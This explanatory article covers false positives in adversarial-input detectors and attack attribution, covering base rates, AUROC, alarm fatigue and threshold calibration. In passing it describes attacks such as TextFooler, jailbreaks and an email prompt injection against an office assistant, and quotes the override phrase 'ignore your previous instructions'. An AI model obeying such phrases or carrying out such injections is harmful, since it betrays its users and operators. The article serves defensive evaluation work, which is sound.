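# False positives in adversarial-example detection and attack attribution

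## What do detection and attribution systems decide, and what counts as a false positive?

An adversarial-example detector examines an input to a machine-learning model and decides whether someone built it to make the model fail. An attribution system decides where an attack came from, such as which method produced it or which client sent it. A detector produces a false positive when it flags an input that nobody built as an attack. The corresponding error in attribution, false attribution, means naming the wrong source, or naming one when no attack took place. Both definitions depend on how an input came about, which neither system can observe. Each relies on the input itself, and sometimes on the model's response to it or a record of earlier inputs.

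### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted each pixel value in a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction increased the error of the classifier, GoogLeNet. The photograph looked the same to a human, but the classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Because an image has so many pixels, thousands of these small changes add up to a large change in the output.

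Text can't be changed in invisibly small steps like these, because each word either changes or stays the same. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, a program that deletes each word in turn to find the ones that most affect a classifier's score, then replaces those words with close synonyms until the classifier's label changes. The language model BERT classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 90.9% accuracy, which fell to 13.6% after TextFooler changed about 6% of the words, or about 13 words in a review of average length.

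Attacks on chatbots and other large language models need not be hidden inside something harmless. *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta's documentation for a filter that detects such attacks, distinguishes two forms. A jailbreak is a malicious instruction meant to override a model's safety features. A prompt injection uses outside material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it follow instructions its user never gave. Prompt injection has worked against commercial products. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, cite a crafted email that caused Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. "Adversarial input" covers adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A benign input is one that nobody built to attack the model, however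 unusual it looks.

### From input to alarm

Most detectors compute a score *s*(*x*) for each input *x* and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*. Meta's documentation, for example, gives a score of 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that opens with a command for the model to ignore its previous instructions. The operator decides whether an alarm triggers a block, a slower check or a review by a human analyst. If a system also does attribution, it normally starts only after an alarm.

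Detectors differ mainly in what the score is based on. Some look for unusual internal features, the long lists of intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from each input. An attack may push these numbers into regions that benign inputs rarely reach. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors of this type on language models, including a linear probe, which is essentially a weighted sum of those numbers.

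Other detectors transform the input slightly and check how the output changes. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, compare the model's predictions for an image and a coarser or smoother copy, and flag large differences. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, flag an image if removing noise changes its label. Both methods assume that slight transformations disrupt an attacker's alteration but leave ordinary images recognisable to the model. GoogLeNet, for example, still recognises an ordinary photograph of a zebra after blurring or compression.

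Text classifiers, such as Meta's filter, learn from labelled examples of attacks and ordinary prompts, and classify a prompt by its text alone. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) study such a classifier used as a gateway in front of the language model. A prompt that it blocks never reaches the model, so a false positive leaves the user with no answer.

A detector can also compare each query with earlier ones. An attacker who cannot see inside a model has to search by trial and error, which produces many near-duplicate queries. TextFooler, for example, needed an average of 1,134 queries to BERT per IMDB review. But a harmless client who uploads successive frames of a video sends a rather similar series of queries, which can cause a false positive.

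### Counting the errors

An experiment by Liang and colleagues provides counts that illustrate the basic definitions. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier with the Carlini–Wagner method, which uses optimisation to search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image. They then ran their detector on the altered and original images. They report both error counts and a false-positive rate of 0.90%, which together imply roughly 1,000 benign images.

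| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 984 (true positives) | 11 (false negatives) | 995 |
| Benign images | 9 (false positives) | about 990 (true negatives) | about 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags (984 / 995, or 98.9%). The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 0.9%. Each is calculated from one row of the table. Precision is calculated from the first column and is the share of alarms that are real attacks (984 / 993, or 99.1%). The base rate is the share of all inputs that are attacks, about one half in this experiment. Hardly any real service receives attacks at that rate. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, while the TPR and FPR do not.

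A detector with a graded score has a different table for every threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve draws them all at once, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical. At a threshold so high that nothing exceeds it, the curve sits in the bottom left corner. As the threshold comes down, the curve moves up with each attack caught and to the right with each benign input flagged, until it reaches the top right corner, where the detector flags everything. A useless detector follows the diagonal between the corners. A good one climbs steeply along the left edge before it turns. (The detector of Liang and colleagues only checks whether a label has changed, so at fixed settings it has a single point: 0.9% across, 98.9% up.)

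The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign input, with ties counted as one half. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) computes it this way. AUROC is convenient because it is a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold, but it can be badly misleading. On Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the older version of the filter has an AUROC of 0.987 on English prompts and the newer one 0.998, but at an FPR of 1% the older version catches 21.2% of attacks and the newer one 97.5%.

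The strip of the ROC graph between an FPR of 0 and 1% makes up only 1% of the total area, so a detector can perform badly there and still have a high AUROC. A detector that caught nothing until its FPR reached 1.3%, and everything from there on, would have an AUROC of 0.987. If the AUROC is 0.998, the TPR at a 1% FPR must be at least about 80%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators report the TPR at a stated low FPR for each attack family (the attacks that one method produces), with AUROC as a supplement.

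An operator who wants a particular FPR, called the target FPR, usually sets the threshold using a calibration set of benign inputs held out from training. The realised FPR is the rate that threshold gives on other inputs, and it can differ from the target even within one laboratory. Xu and colleagues chose thresholds that at most 5% of their legitimate training images exceeded. On fresh images, the realised rate was 3.98% for handwritten digits and 8.33% for ImageNet photographs.

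### Disputed labels

Every one of these rates presupposes that somebody has sorted the inputs correctly into attacks and benign inputs. For an attack that failed, the sorting is less obvious than it sounds. The image carries a deliberate alteration, yet the model still classifies it correctly. Xu and colleagues keep such images apart from both successful attacks and legitimate images, and give the share that their best detector flags in each group:

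| Image collection | Successful attacks | Failed attacks | Legitimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.15% | 20.00% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 84.53% | 22.22% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 85.94% | 25.00% | 8.33% |

Only the cases in the last column count as false positives. They argue that an alarm over a failed attack is useful because it can reveal an attacker who is still searching. But they exclude failed attacks from their AUROC because it is unclear what the correct output would be.

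How an evaluation counts failed attacks changes its results. When Xu and colleagues set their digit detector to an FPR of 0.40%, it caught 78.75% of the successful attacks but only 69.08% of all attacks, including failed ones. Counting the failed attacks as benign inputs would have raised the FPR instead.

Deciding what counts as an attack is harder with language models, because an attack can fail at many points. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses entries from a public contest in which participants attacked an email assistant. The data cover six stages, from the assistant retrieving the email to full success, which occurred in 0.814% of entries in one phase of the contest and 0.337% in the other. If only full success counted as an attack, more than 99% of these deliberate attempts would be negatives, and every alarm over one of them would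 be a false positive. Meta defines an attack by intent, so its filter should flag a prompt that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise interpret their true positive rate (TPR) as the share of attack prompts detected, and warn against reading it as the share of harm prevented. Intent seems the better criterion for counting false positives, since it does not change with the model under attack, but the resulting TPR includes many attacks that would have failed.

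A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 may well fool the model, but an alarm over it is a false positive because nobody attacked anything. Detectors that transform their inputs are prone to this error, because a little smoothing can change the label the model gives an ambiguous image. Liang and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet photographs by reducing the number of intensity levels. With two levels, their method detected 94% of the attacks, but only 58% of its alarms were real attacks. With six levels, it detected 85% of the attacks, and 91% of its alarms were real.

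Inputs with ordinary noise should also count as benign. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise mostly cancels out in a model's calculations, whereas an attack of the same size pushes every pixel in the harmful direction. An operator may reasonably want a warning about any prediction that looks unreliable, but that is a different decision from detecting attacks and needs a separate error count.

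Harmless prompts can also contain attack wording, such as a security teacher's question about why "ignore your previous instructions" works. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 benign prompts that discuss security, system prompts or attacks without attempting an attack. To check the labels, two annotators reviewed 200 of them, the second without seeing the first one's answers. They agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases, so people can tell such prompts from attacks quite reliably. The one dispute concerned a stock refusal message from a content-moderation system.

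The detectors did much worse. A fine-tuned classifier flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts drawn from public collections, compared with 1.2% of the benign prompts in its ordinary test set. A simple list of keyword rules flagged 23% of the harmless security prompts but caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test. Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, so the percentages don't estimate the false positive rate on everyday traffic.

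A harmless text can also resemble an attack without mentioning one. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks an AI agent to do something other than what its user requested. A note asking people to bring a laptop to a workshop falls outside this definition because it addresses human readers, but probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 90% of such notes across six models. Commands are also common in legitimate work. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) takes its benign test cases from the chatbots of Singapore's public service, and they include complex workflow instructions that look like attacks. A broader definition worsens the problem. Meta's first filter had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions unintentionally, and Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful.

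### What attribution may name

Once an alarm has gone off, "where did this come from?" can have several kinds of answer:

- the attack algorithm, that is, the method that computed the alteration;
- the targeted model, the network against which the attacker worked the input out;
- poisoned data, meaning training examples that somebody planted so that the model would later misbehave;
- the model copy, where a provider gives each customer a slightly different version and the attacker used one of them;
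- the responsible party: a person, a client account or an organisation.

In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise which of three algorithms had produced an altered image and, in further tests, which network architecture and settings the attacker had used. They wanted to help identify the threat group behind an attack. But the algorithms and tools are publicly available, so even correctly identifying the method gives only one clue to who used it.

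The classifier built by Dotter and colleagues performs closed-set attribution, meaning that it must choose from a fixed list of attacks. They note that a practical system would need open-set attribution, which can also answer "unknown", and they assume that something else has already established that each input is adversarial. If an input is actually benign, a closed-set classifier has no correct answer available. It would name an attack algorithm for each of the nine benign digits that the detector of Liang and colleagues flagged, even if it never confused one real attack with another. Researchers usually compute accuracy on attacked images only, which misses this error. To measure it, they would need to run benign inputs through the detector and the attribution step together.

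An attribution that names an innocent person, client or organisation is a false accusation. Xu and colleagues suggest that the operator of an online classifier might use alarms to identify and exclude malicious clients. At a false-positive rate of 0.9%, a client who sends 500 ordinary images would trigger four or five alarms on average.

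## Why can a detector with few errors still produce mostly false alarms?

When half of its inputs were attacks, 99.1% of the alarms from Liang and colleagues' detector were correct. On a service where one input in a thousand is an attack, the same error rates would make about 90% of its alarms false. For every attack, there would be 999 benign inputs, each with a 0.9% chance of causing an alarm, which adds up to about nine false alarms.

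### Precision and the base rate

Write *π* for the base rate. Flagged attacks then make up a share *π* × TPR of all inputs, and flagged benign inputs a share (1 − *π*) × FPR. Precision is the flagged attacks divided by everything flagged:

precision = *π* × TPR / [*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR]

This follows from Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm.

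Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 90%. The detector catches 900 attacks. At an FPR of 1% it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 benign inputs, so its precision is 900 / 10,890, or 8.3%. At an FPR of 0.01% it flags only about 100 benign inputs, and precision rises to 90%.

Raising the TPR would hardly have improved precision. A detector that caught all 1,000 attacks at an FPR of 1% would have a precision of 9.1%. Halving the FPR to 0.5% while keeping the TPR at 90% would give 15.3%. For half of the alarms to be real at that TPR, the FPR would have to be about 0.09%. The table gives the precision for other base rates, also at a TPR of 90%.

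| Share of inputs that are attacks | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% | 47.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When attacks become ten times rarer, the FPR must fall roughly tenfold to keep precision the same. Shire and Kim report that precision on their benchmark fell as attacks became rarer, from 0.893 at nine benign inputs per attack to 0.070 at 999.

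### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this arithmetic to programs that search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy alone and forgetting how rare the thing it tests for is.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. The site writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of only 66%, or 58% with a more realistic TPR of 70%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2% even if every intrusion were caught, and Axelsson writes that at this level "no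 one will care less when the alarm goes off".

Axelsson's conclusion that the FPR is the limiting factor follows from the fact that it can vary far more than the TPR. The TPR cannot exceed 100%, so a detector that already catches 70% of intrusions can raise it by a factor of 1.4 at most. The FPR can be too high by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, and the formula multiplies it by 0.99998, the share of records that are harmless. When Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests, several detectors had FPRs ten to a thousand times too high, although a few of the best came close to meeting it.

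Inputs that the detector passes are almost always benign. In the one-million-input example at an FPR of 1%, it passes 989,110 inputs, and only 100 of them are attacks. But passing every input would be nearly as reliable, since 99.9% of the inputs are benign.

Axelsson's figures depend heavily on two assumptions. He guessed the base rate, and called such probabilities "subjective at present". He also chose to count ten log records as one event, which gave the site 100,000 events a day and, at an FPR of 1 in 100,000, one false alarm a day. A detector that judged every record separately at that FPR would produce ten. The required FPR therefore depends on the site and on the unit that the detector judges, so his figure of 1 in 100,000 isn't a general standard. His argument still holds for any reasonable choice of numbers, as long as attacks are rare. *PromptShield* (2025) likewise argues that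 because most inputs to a deployed prompt-injection detector are benign, a low FPR matters more than ordinary training objectives allow for.

### What false alarms cost

When a false alarm blocks an input, the person who sent it bears the consequences. The evidence here consists of complaints and company statements, with few measured rates. SC Media reported that users of Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, had seen its safeguards flag ordinary programming conversations, structural biology work and security teaching material. On a help page about the filters of an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic warns that they can react to git commit hashes, the hexadecimal strings that identify saved versions of code. Anthropic advises users to add an explanation around these strings, which leaves customers with some of the work of preventing false positives.

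Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that restrictions on using its model Fable 5 to develop frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. That would be 300 inputs in a million, so the FPR could hardly be above 0.03%, but precision could still be almost anything. If 30 inputs in a million broke the rule, at least 270 of the 300 would be false alarms. Anthropic later decided to make these restrictions visible to users, and warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Visibility also helps with counting errors, because users can't report a mistake if they don't know that a filter has intervened.

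A single false alarm can stop an entire automated task. An AI agent works by calling tools, such as a calendar search or a bank transfer, and a detector may screen everything the tools return. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging jobs, with no attack present. This produced 339 harmless outputs. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of them and would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of the outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a message confirming that a password had changed.

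The higher alarm rate for tasks than for outputs is another example of Axelsson's unit problem. The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, and one alarm was enough to stop a task. If errors were independent, an FPR of 1% would stop about 3.4% of tasks of that length, but about 40% of tasks with 50 tool calls. Some detectors in Liu's test caused little disruption. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of the outputs and would have stopped 2.1% of the tasks, and a detector from Horizon-Labs flagged no outputs.

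When people have to check the alarms, false ones take up their time and eventually wear down their attention. Most of the research on this comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and the figure in the title is a lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false. The study recruited through senior managers, mostly in Britain, so it is better evidence of how analysts think than of how common the problem is.

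The interviews also showed that analysts mean different things by "false positive". Many alarms are "benign triggers", in which the detection rule works as written but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off a database-attack alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Such an alarm is still a false positive, but an analyst may not blame the tool for it. This difference in usage may explain why the staff interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) did not regard false positives as a major problem.

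Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, could count. They obtained 115 million network alerts from one American supercomputing centre, covering 2018 to 2022, and sorted the 14.4 million from the last 20 months by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27.37% |
| Benign triggers | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |

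The 0.01% counts only successful attacks, so it is not the precision. If failed attacks count too, precision was between 27% and 51%, depending on what the unknown alerts were. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of attacks. One compromised database server set off 1,101 alerts in November 2021, out of 1,114 for all successful attacks over the 20 months. Despite their number, the network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 successful attacks that the team investigated.

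In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who sort them. Volunteers, recruited mainly from computing courses and mailing lists at one university, judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. Median precision, here the share of escalated alarms that were real, was 0.80 in the 50% group and 0.33 in the 86% group. The 86% group also took about 40% longer, but the groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised.

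Bayes' rule, rather than worse judgement, accounts for most of the fall in precision. Participants in the 50% group recognised 78% of real attacks on average and, judging from their mean precision, wrongly escalated roughly 20% of false alarms. People with those error rates would reach a precision of about 39% on the other group's alarms, close to that group's actual mean of 42%. Overall correctness was practically the same, at 75% and 76%. The extra time the slower group took is more informative. At its average of 21.4 seconds per alarm, sorting the 10,890 daily alarms in the one-million-input example would take 65 hours, compared with six hours at an FPR of 0.01%, and real investigations take far longer than a classroom exercise.

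An experiment lasting under an hour cannot show the effects of months of false alarms. Layman and Roden cite earlier studies in which operators told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time obeyed it at about the same rate. Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* describes a "no threat" bias among analysts who see many false alarms. The usual example is the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A detection tool flagged the intruders' software, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's ability to delete malicious files automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues link such decisions to mistrust after many false alarms, but they suggest scepticism only as a possible reason the alarm was ignored.

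More often, people keep a detector running and narrow what it flags. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks in computer logs. Maintainers added exceptions to suppress false alarms 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exceptions were still in force three years later. Some are hard to exploit because they cover only a program in a protected system folder. But an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exceptions based on file paths by choosing a suitable file name, so exceptions meant to reduce false positives can create lasting false negatives.

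### Weighing false alarms against misses

If both kinds of error have a known cost, the best decision for each input follows from a short calculation. Let a false alarm cost *a*, a missed attack cost *m*, and let *p* be the probability that the input is an attack. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*) × *a* on average, and letting it pass costs *p* × *m*. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*)

*From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The operator should then block any input whose probability of being harmful is above 1/101, or about 1%, so even an input that is 98% likely to be harmless should be blocked.

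Low precision can therefore be acceptable. With these costs, the false alarms in the one-million-input example cost 9,990 at an FPR of 1%, and the 100 missed attacks cost 10,000. Reducing the FPR to 0.01% would save about 9,890, the cost of about 99 more misses. If the stricter threshold pushed the TPR below about 80%, the operator would be worse off, even though nearly nine in ten alarms would be real.

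Anthropic made this argument for Fable 5's biology safeguards. It writes that it expected to block many legitimate questions and send them to a less capable model, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The argument works best in cases like this, where the block is automatic, so it doesn't wear out an analyst, and the weaker model reduces the inconvenience to the user. It is much weaker when a person has to act on each alarm, because people who see mostly false alarms may ignore the real ones too.

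It also has no natural stopping point. In the example, once a miss is considered more than 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, refusing all million inputs does less harm than accepting them all. Nobody can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened, and a large enough estimate will justify any FPR. Even a modest-sounding limit on misses can lead to many false alarms. The systems that Lan and colleagues tested missed fewer than 1% of attacks only when they sent over 91.8% of inputs to a second model for review, and they then blocked between 40% and 46% of benign inputs.

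The rule is also hard to apply in practice because it requires a probability, and a detector's score usually isn't one. Lan and colleagues ran the larger Prompt Guard 2 on 41,981 attacks. At a cut-off of 0.5, it missed 39,119 of them, giving the missed attacks an average attack probability of 1.07%. A standard rescaling, fitted on separate data, raised that average to 28.7% without changing the order of the inputs. With a cut-off near 1%, the decision on many of these attacks would depend on the rescaling.

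Even a well-fitted probability is correct only for the base rate in the data it was fitted to. Suppose a detector's probabilities are correct for a test set that is half attacks. An input that it scores at 50% would have only a 0.1% probability of being an attack on a service where one input in a thousand is an attack. To apply the 1% cut-off on that service, the operator would have to flag inputs that the detector scores above 91%. If attacks were ten times rarer, that threshold would rise to 99%.

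The operator usually doesn't know which of these base rates applies and can't work it out from the number of alarms alone. In the one-million-input example, there are 10,890 alarms a day. If the FPR is exactly 1%, there were 1,000 attacks, but if it is 1.09%, benign inputs alone would produce about that many alarms. Checking the alarms by hand would show how many are real, but not how many attacks the detector missed. Finding one missed attack would require checking about 10,000 unflagged inputs on average.

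Attackers can also change the number and form of their attacks. Axelsson noted that in a large American test of intrusion detectors, detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors' designers had not seen. Operators can collect benign inputs now but not future attacks, so many set the threshold to meet a target FPR and accept whatever TPR results.

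## How is a threshold set to keep the false-positive rate below a target?

The simplest way to set a threshold for a target FPR of *α* is to take the (1 − *α*) quantile of the scores in the calibration set. For a 2% target, the threshold is the score that 98% of the calibration inputs do not exceed. The realised FPR can miss the target because the calibration set is a sample of benign inputs.

### The plain quantile

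*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this method for SAEgis, which detects altered images sent to vision-language models (models that take images as well as text). SAEgis adds a sparse autoencoder to the model, a small network that learns to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few active features, here 64 out of 32,768 for each part of the image. The developers compared 800 clean images with 100 attacked ones and kept the 256 features whose activity rose most under attack. An image's score is the average number of these features active in each part of the image.

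To set a threshold for a 2% target, the developers scored another 100 clean images and took the 98% quantile, which leaves two scores above it. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most 2% only on those 100 images, although the developers write that it "ensures" the detector flags at most 2% of clean images. Their published precision and recall imply that the version combining three layers of the model raised zero to five false alarms on 100 new clean images from the same collection, depending on the collection and the attack.

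Some of that variation comes from the small test sets, but the threshold also varies by chance because it depends on the few highest of 100 scores. If no two images have the same score, the 100 calibration scores divide the scale into 101 gaps, and a new clean image is equally likely to fall in any of them. Three of the gaps lie above the threshold, so the average FPR is 3/101, or 3.0%, rather than 2%. The FPR would exceed 2% for 68% of calibration sets of this size and 5% for 12% of them.

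### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods correct the count by including the new input in it. The conformal p-value of an input *x* with score *s*(*x*) is

*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as *s*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of calibration inputs. The detector flags *x* if *p*(*x*) is at most *α*. The numerator is the rank of the new score, counted from the top, among all *n* + 1 scores. If the new input is benign and comes from the same source as the calibration inputs, every rank is equally likely. The chance that it takes one of the top *α*(*n* + 1) ranks is therefore at most *α*. Ties can only lower that chance, because the formula ranks the new score below every score it ties with.

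This reasoning requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. A detector that assigned random scores would also meet the target, but it would flag attacks no more often than benign inputs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes nonconform, an open-source library that applies the rule to the scores of existing anomaly detectors.

With 200 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the detector flags an input if at most nine calibration scores are at least as high as its own. This guarantees a false-positive rate of at most (1 + 9) / 201, or 4.98%, whereas allowing ten such scores would raise the limit to (1 + 10) / 201, or 5.47%. The guaranteed rate is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that this may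 not satisfy an operator who has only one calibration set and will use it for a long time.

To see how far one set can stray, give each benign input a number: the share of all benign inputs that score above it. These numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a threshold placed at an input's score has an FPR equal to that input's number. The threshold here is the tenth-highest of 200 calibration scores, so the realised FPR behaves like the tenth-smallest of 200 random numbers between 0 and 1. It follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, which has these properties:

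mean = 10 / 201 = 4.98%

standard deviation = √[10 × 191 / (201² × 202)] = 1.53 percentage points

For 95% of calibration sets, the realised FPR lies between 2.4% and 8.4%. For 45% of them, it is above the 5% target.

An experiment with the same sample size and target found almost the same spread. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (Samaraweera and Shekhar, 2026) studied a detector of watermarked text. A watermarking model secretly favours about half of its vocabulary at each step, and the detector checks whether a text contains more of the favoured words than expected by chance. A false positive is an unmarked text that the detector flags as watermarked. Samaraweera and Shekhar drew 200 of 1,000 unmarked texts at random to set a threshold for a 5% target, tested it on the other 800, and repeated this 20 times.

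The measured FPR averaged 4.84% and ranged from 2.38% to 8.62%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 points. The Beta distribution predicts a standard deviation of 1.53 points from the choice of threshold alone, and counting alarms in only 800 texts raises the prediction to 1.71. The FPR can therefore vary this much without a fault in the detector or a change in the texts. The variation also affected detection, with the TPR averaging 77.8% and having a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

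Taking the threshold from a formula would have been worse. The detector's score is a z-score, and if the theory behind it held exactly, 5% of unmarked texts would score above 1.64. In the one split that Samaraweera and Shekhar report in detail, 12.5% of the unmarked test texts scored above 2.01, so a threshold of 1.64 would have flagged at least that many.

Tied scores are a problem when a detector can output only a few distinct values. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two language models for the probability that each email in a mixture of phishing, spam and legitimate mail was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 distinct answers and GPT-4o gave 10. The table compares a threshold tuned on a validation set with a conformal threshold computed from 2,000 legitimate emails, both with a 1% false-positive target.

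| Model | FPR, tuned | FPR, conformal | TPR, tuned | TPR, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The validation set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, which is too many for chance to explain the rise from 1% to 4%. The tuned threshold probably fell on a score that many legitimate emails shared, so the detector flagged all of them. If so, the conformal rule did better here mainly because it handles ties cautiously. That caution also reduced GPT-4o's detections by a third. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three of them, the number of distinct scores rose to 105, and the conformal threshold caught 73.2% of attacks at an FPR of 0.5%.

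### The Neyman–Pearson rule

An operator with a single calibration set may prefer a rule whose threshold has a high probability of meeting the target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) give such a rule in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They first simulated 1,000 data sets and set a threshold for each so that at most 5% of its benign points exceeded it. The true FPR was above 5% for about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

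Their rule sorts the *n* calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the *k*-th as the threshold. The true FPR exceeds *α* only if this threshold lies below the true (1 − *α*) quantile of benign scores. Nobody knows where that quantile is, but the *k*-th score can lie below it only if at least *k* of the *n* scores do. Each score falls below it with probability 1 − *α*. The number that do so is like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin, which gives

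P(true FPR > *α*) ≤ Σ C(*n*, *j*) (1 − *α*)^*j* *α*^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. The operator picks a tolerance *δ*, such as 5%, and takes the smallest *k* that keeps the sum at or below it. A larger *k* would also be safe, but it would raise the threshold and miss more attacks.

With 200 calibration inputs, a 5% target and *δ* = 5%, the answer is *k* = 196. The three methods then compare as follows, assuming no ties:

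| Method | Calibration scores above the threshold | Average FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 10 | 5.5% | 58% |
| Conformal | 9 | 5.0% | 45% |
| Neyman–Pearson | 4 | 2.5% | 2.6% |

The plain and conformal thresholds differ by one calibration score, so the choice between them matters little unless the sample is tiny. The Neyman–Pearson threshold is much stricter and halves the average FPR, but it misses any attack that scores between it and the other two. More calibration data means fewer missed attacks. With 50,000 inputs and a target of 0.1%, the Neyman–Pearson rule leaves 38 calibration scores above the threshold, and the average FPR is 0.078%.

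A small sample may not allow any threshold at all. The strictest one available is the highest calibration score, where *k* = *n* and the sum shrinks to (1 − *α*)^*n*. For this to be at most *δ*, the sample size must satisfy

*n* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

Guaranteeing a false-positive rate below *α* with 95% confidence requires at least roughly 3/*α* benign inputs. A 2% target requires 149, so no threshold set from the 100 images used for SAEgis could have guaranteed that target at 95% confidence.

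The minimum number of benign inputs is rarely enough in practice. The threshold is then the highest benign score, so one outlier can push it above most attacks. The average FPR is also only about a third of the target, so the detector misses attacks it could have caught. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) estimates that an operator needs about 4/(*r*²*α*) benign inputs to know the FPR to within a relative margin *r*.

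| Target FPR | Neyman–Pearson minimum, 95% confidence | FPR known to within ±50% | FPR known to within ±25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
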